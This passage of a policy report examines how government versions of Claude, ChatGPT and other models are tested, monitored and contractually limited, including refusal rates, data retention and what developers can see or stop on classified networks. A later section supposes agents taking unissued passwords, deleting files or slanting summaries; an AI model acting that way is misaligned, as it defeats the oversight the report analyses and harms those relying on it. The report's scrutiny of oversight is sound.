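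In June, Anthropic described monitoring across sessions as necessary, but it has temporarily given this up for the exempt customers. Its usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, and it can withdraw the exemption if a customer misuses the model, though misuse will be harder to detect without the records. The exemption is mainly for internal business applications used by customers' employees, but some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic has not said how many organisations have the exemption.

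### When a cloud company serves the model

Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, often because they already keep their data there. Anthropic applies the 30-day rule on all of these services, but which company holds the data varies. Amazon or Google keeps the stored conversations when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Amazon also offers Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data as it does for direct customers. On Microsoft's service, a customer with zero retention has to set up a separate subscription to use the newest models.

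A customer could therefore use the same model under the same written rules and still leave its records with a different company. If a pattern of misuse spanned several clouds, each provider would hold only part of the evidence. Anthropic would need a way to combine it, and the cloud companies would have to protect their customers' privacy while helping.

OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier permissive model. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reported that OpenAI might limit the model's use with zero data retention or through third-party platforms, where the company can see less about who is using it and why. Such a limit preserves monitoring, but it can exclude defenders such as hospitals and banks that bought AI on those terms because of their privacy obligations.

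## What companies have disclosed about their government models

Developers publish far less about the models they adapt for national security work than about their commercial models, even though government agencies often buy AI through the same cloud companies as banks and hospitals. A commercial model usually has a public system card, but often the only public information about a national security version is its launch announcement.

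### Claude Gov and the promise of equal testing

Anthropic announced Claude Gov on 6 June 2025, when national security agencies were already using it. The company said the models handled defence documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to intelligence agencies better, and would "refuse less" when working with classified information. A person familiar with the product said it could run in top secret environments (Nextgov/FCW, *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*). Anthropic's chief executive wrote that by February 2026 agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

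Some of the missing refusals would be unhelpful in government work. A public model might reasonably decline to summarise a document marked secret, because it could be a leak. Intelligence analysts routinely handle such documents, so the same refusal would waste their time without making anyone safer.

The announcement does not explain how Anthropic changed the refusals. Anthropic could have trained the model further, given it standing instructions describing its users, or loosened separate classifiers. Standing instructions are easy to reverse, but further training might also weaken refusals that Anthropic meant to keep, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon. An outside tester would want to know which method Anthropic used before deciding what to check.

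Anthropic made one specific claim about the safety of its Claude Gov models, that they "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". The claim includes no results, so Claude Gov could have done worse than the public models on the same tests. It also leaves open whether Anthropic ran every test on the finished government version or relied partly on results for the model that version was based on.

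Anthropic discloses much more about its public models than about Claude Gov. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic lists on its Transparency Hub the protections it applied against chemical and biological misuse, summarises the main safety tests and refers readers to the full system card. No system card for Claude Gov appears to be public. The closest equivalent is the short alignment assessment in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which came more than eight months after the Claude Gov announcement and had some material removed.

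Anthropic could settle much of the doubt by testing its public and government models on the same dangerous requests and publishing how often each refused. Publishing those rates would probably reveal nothing about the agencies' work.

### Who does what when Claude goes through Amazon and Palantir

Claude reaches classified networks through other companies. Before Claude Gov, government customers could get two Claude 3 models through Amazon's hosting. In July 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov ran on Amazon's infrastructure and that Palantir had built Claude into "mission workflows" on classified networks.

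Each organisation in this chain controls something that affects safety. Anthropic trains the model, tests it before handover and writes the usage policy. Amazon runs the computers, so it has to keep intruders out. Palantir's software connects the model to databases and tools, which largely determines how much damage a mistake could do. The agency chooses the users and the tasks, and only the agency can see the whole operation. This division follows from what each one controls, but the companies do not say in their announcements who must test the combined system, read the logs, or tell Anthropic when Claude goes wrong.

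The biggest gap is in testing Claude together with Palantir's software. Anthropic can check whether Claude takes reckless shortcuts, but it may never have seen the tools Claude will use. If Palantir doesn't test the two together either, only the Pentagon's evaluations could find a problem before operational use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those.

A developer's rules also may not apply when another company supplies its model. TechRadar reported that the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud while OpenAI prohibited military use. Microsoft licensed the technology, and its service was not subject to the same policies. A usage policy therefore offers little protection unless every reseller has to pass it on.

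Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data and AI platform, had replaced Claude with other models months before September 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. In the remarks Vincent quotes, Michael discusses speed and preference but gives no figures for errors or for actions outside a model's permissions. Michael also called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Using several models makes the department less dependent on one company but gives it more combinations of model and software to test.

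### OpenAI's products for government

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. Agencies host it in their own Microsoft cloud accounts, where they can manage security, privacy and legal compliance themselves. It offered GPT-4o, also OpenAI's flagship model for the public, so faults that public users found were likely to be relevant to agencies too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) describes no separate safety tests and does not explain who would watch for misuse.

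More than 90,000 people at over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had already sent 18 million messages through ChatGPT since 2024. Los Alamos National Laboratory was studying how scientists could safely use models such as GPT-4o for biological research in the laboratory. The study is a useful safety check, but it covers only one kind of work at one customer.

In June 2025 OpenAI combined its public-sector products under the name OpenAI for Government and added custom national security models "on a limited basis". OpenAI (2025) disclosed even less about these models than Anthropic did about Claude Gov. It did not describe how they differed from public models or what tests they had passed.

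In both announcements, OpenAI made agencies' use subject to its usage policies. When it announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in February 2026, it instead described safeguards "supporting all lawful uses" and did not mention the usage policies. The policies may still apply, but OpenAI did not explain in the announcement what happens when a lawful request violates them.

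### The July 2025 awards, and how little is known about Google and xAI

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military, intelligence and business tasks. CDAO (2025) described the companies as pioneers in addressing AI's risks, but it set out no safety tests that their models would have to pass.

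Anthropic said it would fine-tune its prototypes on Pentagon data, which means training an existing model further on the department's own material. This should make the model more useful, but Anthropic did not mention any plan to repeat its safety tests on the fine-tuned version.

OpenAI had announced its award a month earlier, giving examples of the work that included improving health care for military families, analysing purchasing data and defending computer networks. The contract papers The Intercept later obtained describe a wider purpose for all four awards, including "warfighting" and military intelligence. The government blacked out much of the text. It also hid the descriptions of work added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

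The contracts let the Pentagon give the companies test datasets for military uses and briefings on its missions and threats. This could improve safety, because a developer that knows what soldiers will ask can build more realistic tests. The papers do not show whether any company built such tests.

Google's contract calls for the company to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. In its public comment on the award, Google promised innovation and efficiency in general terms. Neither Google nor xAI answered The Intercept's questions, and the released documents contain almost nothing about how either company tests or monitors military versions of its models.

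A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release those two companies' agreements for classified networks, so the documents don't show that the companies have no oversight.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

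GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, at first offered only Google's Gemini. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude but dropped it because of its dispute with Anthropic. It added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Vincent reported that all three models run at Impact Level 5. Approval at that level does not show that a model's answers are accurate or that its safeguards work.

GenAI.mil's limits may protect users from some mistakes. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents or connect the model to their inbox. A model without those permissions can't send an email or delete a file by itself, though it can still give bad advice. The limits may not have applied to everyone, since a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors to build agents in July.

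Reliance can grow even without agents. Another official refused to see staff who had not put their work through AI at least once. That official admitted the technology was imperfect and wanted people to learn to use it, but such a rule also makes a model's errors more likely to end up in finished work.

OpenAI has disclosed more than Google or xAI about the protections it plans to use on classified networks. It said it would not supply models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. It had previously stayed out of classified deployment because it did not think its safeguards were ready, but it did not explain what had since changed.

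OpenAI also wrote that other AI labs had reduced or removed safeguards for national security customers, but it did not name the labs or give evidence. Claude Gov partly fits the description because it refuses less with classified material. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released for vetted security workers about ten weeks after the statement, also partly fits. The comparison between companies means little without refusal rates for particular kinds of request.

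In March, The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had published only snippets of its Pentagon agreement. Documents released later raised doubts about how the company had described it. One version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number.

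OpenAI said that the first document was a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not include it. The Pentagon also called it a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the released papers marks them as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI.

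OpenAI's denial is specific, but the lawyer's reversal leaves doubt about what the company signed. In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. The contract terms alone would not establish how often the model it received refuses, because OpenAI could have lowered the refusal rate without being required to.

Other companies have since made agreements with the Pentagon. PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* names Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The War Department's list for its classified networks has eight suppliers. Some mainly sell cloud services or chips, so these lists don't show which models the military is using or which safeguards are on.

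### Agencies that used Mythos during the dispute

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 16 April 2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing federal use of Mythos Preview.

Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos. One source said use was also spreading elsewhere in the department. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story. If the sources were right, the military was using more of Anthropic's technology while arguing in court that the technology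 threatened national security.

Anthropic had not named the NSA among its partners. Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model, though other organisations mostly used it to look for flaws in their own systems. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, and finding flaws in those would help it break in. Anthropic limited Project Glasswing partners to cybersecurity work, but it is not publicly known whether the NSA accepted that limit or any others.

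In June, technology leaders at civilian agencies complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on getting or using Mythos, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, got full access at about the same time, but a week later the White House still had not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). By July, CISA was reportedly using it to scan government code for bugs (Stanciuc, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, 2026).

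Access to the newer Mythos 5 changed several times within weeks. Parts of the NSA lost access after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). By 27 June Anthropic had permission to restore Mythos for selected organisations, according to Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). A few days later the government was preparing to lift its export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

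Anthropic published far more about Mythos Preview than about Claude Gov, for which it announced the customers and intended uses but few test results. Mythos's test results are public, and its long system card is useful evidence about the agencies' model if they received the version it describes. However, the agencies' use of Mythos became known mainly through anonymous sources.

Much less is public about comparable offers to other governments. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they had access to Mythos Preview through the UK AI Security Institute. The institute publishes some of its test results, but these don't show whether British intelligence agencies also use the models it tests in operations.

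### Disclosure at each step of the safety process

The table covers government versions and deployments. "Disclosed" means outsiders have specific facts to examine. "Asserted" means the company made a claim without enough detail to check it. "Silent" means the announcements and records discussed above contain no such claim.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Asserted: custom models that refuse less with classified material | Asserted: no models without safety training | Silent | Silent |
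| Tests of dangerous capability | Asserted: same testing as other Claude models | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Alignment assessment | Partly disclosed: short assessment with some material removed | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Safeguards | Asserted: strict usage policies | Asserted: its own safety stack and classifiers | Silent | Silent |
| Monitoring and response | Disclosed in court: Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down | Asserted: cleared staff "in the loop" | Silent | Silent |
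| Publication of results | Partly disclosed: a section of one risk report | Silent: contract excerpts but no test results | Silent | Silent |

*The Google and xAI columns rest on contract papers and press reports, so either company may have disclosed more in its own publications.*

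## What the Pentagon contract terms allow and who can enforce them

A contract can limit how officials use a model on a classified network, even where the developer has no technical control over it. But the limit has little force unless someone notices violations and can act on them. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in early 2026 over who should set these limits. OpenAI then published parts of its own agreement with the Pentagon.

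### Anthropic's exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government agency's mission and legal powers if it judges that the contract and safeguards limit the harm enough. As ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* points out, the clause gives the public no way to learn which exceptions the company has granted.

Anthropic described its first exceptions, which in 2024 allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, the level below the one at which its safety framework required stronger protections against weapons misuse.

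Anthropic seems to have widened the exceptions later, since agencies went on to use Claude for cyber operations. It still refused two uses, and Amodei wrote that neither had ever been part of its Pentagon contracts.

One was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei's main example was that the government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that some of this may be legal, but only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

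The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought they might prove critical to national defence but objected that today's frontier models are too unreliable to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the department had not accepted.

Emil Michael of the Pentagon described much broader restrictions. He told Pirate Wires that he found 25 pages of terms, including a ban on using Anthropic's AI to plan strikes. In a Reuters report by Stone, he described dozens of restrictions on commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America, without naming the company. His account and the narrower one could both be accurate if Anthropic had offered to drop most of its older limits by February. Amodei did refer to "expansive terms" that the company had proposed, but without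 the full contracts, outsiders can't tell whether this explains the difference.

### Why the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use"

Hegseth set a very different rule in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted on 9 January. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

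The military still has to obey the law under this rule, but as Defense One (2026) explained, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general. The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Many limits on military AI are Pentagon policy, which the board could presumably waive. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

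Pentagon officials gave several reasons. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, Michael argued mainly on democratic grounds that Congress writes the laws, agencies write the regulations, and no single company should add its own rules on top. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell making much the same point about operational decisions.

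Michael also feared that a model might "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the terms of service. He wanted to be free to automate, saying that a crew might have 90 seconds to shoot down a hypersonic missile and that a person may react too slowly to a swarm of drones. In an Associated Press report carried by The Republic, he traced the dispute to a debate about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme.

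The democratic argument is good against a company that wants to approve missions one by one, which Amodei said Anthropic had never tried to do, but weaker against one that declines to sell a product for a particular use. Contractors can negotiate such limits, and Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that their rights depend on how the government buys the product, the type of contract and its terms. The fear of a sudden stop is only partly justified. Anthropic had no way to shut down the Pentagon's copy of Claude, but a model can refuse a request without any action by the company.

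The day before the talks collapsed, Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. ClickOrlando (2026) reported his statement alongside Anthropic's reply that the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress". The two sides meant different things by surveillance, so the Pentagon could say it did not want mass surveillance and still have reason to resist a ban. Amodei wanted to rule out some analysis of purchased data that is currently legal, which a promise to obey the law would not do.

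### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI first published several clauses of its 27 February agreement, then two more on 2 March after a public backlash. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that the company's chief executive had called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Tech Policy Press found this perplexing, because the first two looked the same as the demands that had caused Anthropic's talks to fail. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law, offers an explanation in *Military AI Policy by Contract*: Anthropic reportedly wanted outright bans that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI defined its limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets.

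| Term | What it forbids | Who might notice a breach | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" | Unlawful use | Military lawyers and inspectors | The Pentagon, Congress or a court |
| Autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where law or policy requires human control | Operators; OpenAI's cleared staff, if they can see the task | Commanders; OpenAI, by blocking requests |
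| High-stakes decisions | Making decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | The official who should have decided | The Pentagon; OpenAI, by blocking requests |
| Domestic surveillance | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Analysts; OpenAI's classifiers | The Pentagon or a court; OpenAI, by blocking requests |
| Intelligence agencies | Use by agencies such as the NSA without further agreement | OpenAI, if it can identify the user's agency | OpenAI, by refusing access |
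| Cloud-only hosting | Running the model on drones or other devices | OpenAI, which would have to supply the copy | OpenAI |

*The last two columns are inferences from the published terms. OpenAI has not described exactly which prompts and logs its staff can see.*

### Weapons and the cloud

The broadest clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", in line with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The published text does not identify those protocols, so outsiders cannot tell whether they impose any limits beyond those in the law.

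The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Where the policy lets a weapon pick its own targets, this clause would not stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

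Definitions are also a difficulty. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. The cloud-only term is the easiest of its terms to check, since OpenAI would know if it had handed over a copy of a model. It also helps prevent the model from being put in a drone that has to work without a connection. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone that flies itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. By that definition, software in the cloud could be the most important part of the weapon.

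### The surveillance wording

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for constrained monitoring. It also barred the model's use in domestic law enforcement except where the law permits, chiefly under the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing. Fortune (2026) reported that legal experts saw a possible gap, because the legality of large-scale analysis of Americans' data is unclear.

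The 2 March additions partly close that gap. They bar the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and record the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. This is a substantial improvement, since purchased data was Amodei's main example.

Tillipman objects to the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of a foreign agent, and the result includes profiles of several hundred Americans. Whether this breaks the contract may depend on how officials describe the task. A similar problem arises under existing law, where agencies collect some Americans' messages "incidentally" while targeting foreigners abroad. Tillipman thinks the qualifier could negate the ban unless the contract defines surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or has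 procedures for handling them. The published clauses do neither. They also don't define "personal or identifiable information", so it is unclear whether they cover anonymised location data that a capable model could link back to named people.

The digital rights group EFF called such phrases "weasel words" and argued that secret agreements and technical assurances have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies. OpenAI replies that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, was not planning any, and agreed to make this explicit. That reassures only those who trust the Pentagon's interpretation of the law, which it could change without telling anyone.

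The exclusion of the NSA is less firm than it sounds. OpenAI wrote that serving the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would require "a new agreement", but Axios quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract. A modification is much easier to make, and the two sides could sign one in private. The exclusion also does not appear in the clauses OpenAI published, only in its account of what the Pentagon had affirmed. It may not cover intelligence staff who work in ordinary military commands.

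### Are the cited laws fixed at signing?

OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes could not loosen the limits. Its national security lead said the company had also meant "all lawful use" to refer to the law as it exists today. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that contract law doesn't usually work this way.

The published wording gives OpenAI's claim some support, but only for Directive 3000.09, which it cites with a date, 25 January 2023. That date is in the sentence about testing autonomous systems. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date, and other clauses refer to "applicable" laws and directives. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names and don't fix a version, since Congress has amended both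 acts many times. An unpublished clause might fix the versions of all the laws and policies, but on the public text OpenAI's claim is plausible for the testing rules and doubtful for the rest.

The answer matters most for Pentagon policy, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. The president can also amend an executive order alone, but changing a statute takes a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put the deadline in early September. No revised version appears to be public as of early December. If the Pentagon relaxes the directive, OpenAI would have to persuade it that the 2023 text still binds them both.

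### Who has the last word on safeguards

Tillipman considers OpenAI's control of its own safeguards potentially the most meaningful protection in the agreement. A classifier can block a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract dispute may take months or years. But the published clauses don't specify whether the safeguard or the "all lawful purposes" term takes precedence when a safeguard blocks a lawful use. Hegseth's strategy suggests that the Pentagon would insist on the lawful use. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

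The June memorandum puts more pressure on this arrangement by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. An OpenAI classifier that blocked a whole category of lawful requests could conflict with this order. An update that the Pentagon had approved probably would not, but needing that approval would mean OpenAI no longer had the "full discretion" it described in February.

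OpenAI's page on the agreement shows no amendment after 2 March. That is weak evidence that the contract has not changed, because the parties could revise it without announcing it.

The cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop" could be well placed to notice a breach, but OpenAI has not said whether they review live requests, look at samples afterwards, or only give advice when asked. It also has not said whether they can stop a request.

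OpenAI says these layers give its agreement more guardrails than Anthropic's had. thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* disputes this, partly on the basis of private sources, and says Anthropic's contract also provided for classifiers, on-site engineers and written red lines. If that is right, the main difference is whether the developer runs the safeguards itself once the military starts using the model.

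### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But Tillipman explains that the standard federal purchasing rules usually require a contractor to keep working during a dispute and seek compensation later. Many AI deals instead seem to use Other Transaction agreements, a flexible type of contract outside those rules, which give the parties only the termination and dispute rights they negotiated. When Tillipman wrote in March, OpenAI had not said which type it had signed.

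Even a clear right to terminate works only after a breach, and using it would also take the model away from every lawful user. Because the meaning of "intentionally" is uncertain, OpenAI could end the contract, lose in court and owe damages.

The government might also stop a company from withdrawing its model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep using it until a replacement was ready. Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, a threat by OpenAI to leave would be more credible, but the Pentagon would also have less reason to fear it.

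### What other companies accepted

Fortune (2026) reported in May that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and that only Anthropic had refused. xAI appears to have agreed early and with few conditions. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quoted an official saying in February that one company was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level". A second source identified the company as xAI.

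During the talks, Woo reported that Google had proposed extra language to prevent some uses of its AI. The Information later obtained wording from the agreement, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reproduced it. Under that wording, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

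Google's wording goes further than OpenAI's published clause by explicitly mentioning target selection. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept the decision about such changes for itself. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised Google in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Nobody has reported whether the Pentagon has asked Google to change a setting.

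Civilian agencies may adopt similar terms. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

### When the model itself misbehaves

Almost all of these terms concern what people choose to do with a model. They cover much less of what an agent might do on its own, such as taking passwords it was not given, deleting files to finish a task or slanting an intelligence summary. The phrase "all lawful purposes" doesn't address these actions, because no official chose them. The word "intentionally" narrows the terms further. If a model compiled files on Americans without being asked, the Pentagon could argue that nobody had intentionally used it for surveillance.

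A few provisions help indirectly. Before AI is deployed in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, the agreement requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions. This testing could catch a model that behaves badly, but the requirement doesn't cover intelligence analysis or office work. Reserving high-stakes decisions for people limits the damage an agent can do by itself, though it offers less protection if the model has misled the person who decides.

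OpenAI's safeguards and its security-cleared alignment researchers are the most likely to catch such behaviour. But the published clauses don't require the Pentagon to keep logs for OpenAI, report incidents to it or replace a faulty model.

The June memorandum deals with the problem more directly by requiring national security agencies to make sure their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The White House also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days, by early October, though agencies may keep some of them classified.

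These duties cover misaligned behaviour as well as ordinary faults, but they fall on the agencies, which know less than the developer about how the model was trained. A developer that found a dangerous fault would need approval for any repair that materially changed the model, though the same rule also guards against careless updates. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as the handling of degraded performance and lost or leaked data, but never uses the term again in its public text. Under that definition, a model that did its job well while exceeding its permissions might not count as an incident.

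In his Pentagon strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he did not define alignment and may have meant agreement within the department. He wanted the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. That may be too short to find rare faults in a new setting, since Anthropic found some of the worst behaviour in Mythos Preview only by watching its staff use the model.

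Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested to DefenseScoop that because the technology "fails in unpredictable ways", a developer should be able to ask what the military is trying to do and help it do that safely. A contract could provide for this by requiring the Pentagon to report serious model failures to cleared staff at the developer. This requirement would be compatible with "any lawful use", because it would give the company information but no veto.

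## What the court record shows about a developer's control in classified networks

Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon produced the best public evidence of what a developer can see and do once its model is on a classified network. Company executives and a senior Pentagon official made sworn statements, and each side's lawyers had good reason to look for mistakes in the other side's statements. But the evidence covers only one developer and one customer, and the lawyers argued about sabotage and free speech, not about whether the arrangement was safe.

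### From the February ultimatum to the lawsuits

The dispute grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

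Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. According to undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and did not complain about the security of its models. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

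Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers on security grounds.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of those laws requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, which remains in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon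 obtains AI during an armed conflict.

### The question about the Venezuela operation

In his memo of 2 March, Michael gave as one reason for the designation that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. The operation was reportedly the one in Venezuela in January, though Judge Lin did not name it. Michael later said under oath that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had made the remark to a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon.

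Anthropic says it never objected. The government did not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon this before the designation. Judge Lin found no evidence of whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use.

In the D.C. Circuit majority's more serious account, the two sides disputed whether the contract's bans covered an ongoing overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. That account is hard to reconcile with Michael's own memo, in which he called the use "clearly permitted". A commander might still find the question unsettling, but a developer that can't see the Pentagon's prompts has few ways to learn what its model is doing other than to ask.

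### What each side swore about access and control

Anthropic's technical evidence came from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Michael responded for the Pentagon in his memo and two sworn statements, and government lawyers developed his argument in their filings.

| Subject | Anthropic's evidence | The Pentagon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how the Pentagon uses Claude | Anthropic cannot see prompts, or the risk scores that a monitoring tool gives them | No contrary evidence |
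| Changing or stopping a deployed model | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down | Michael first said this was "reasonably likely", then stopped making the claim |
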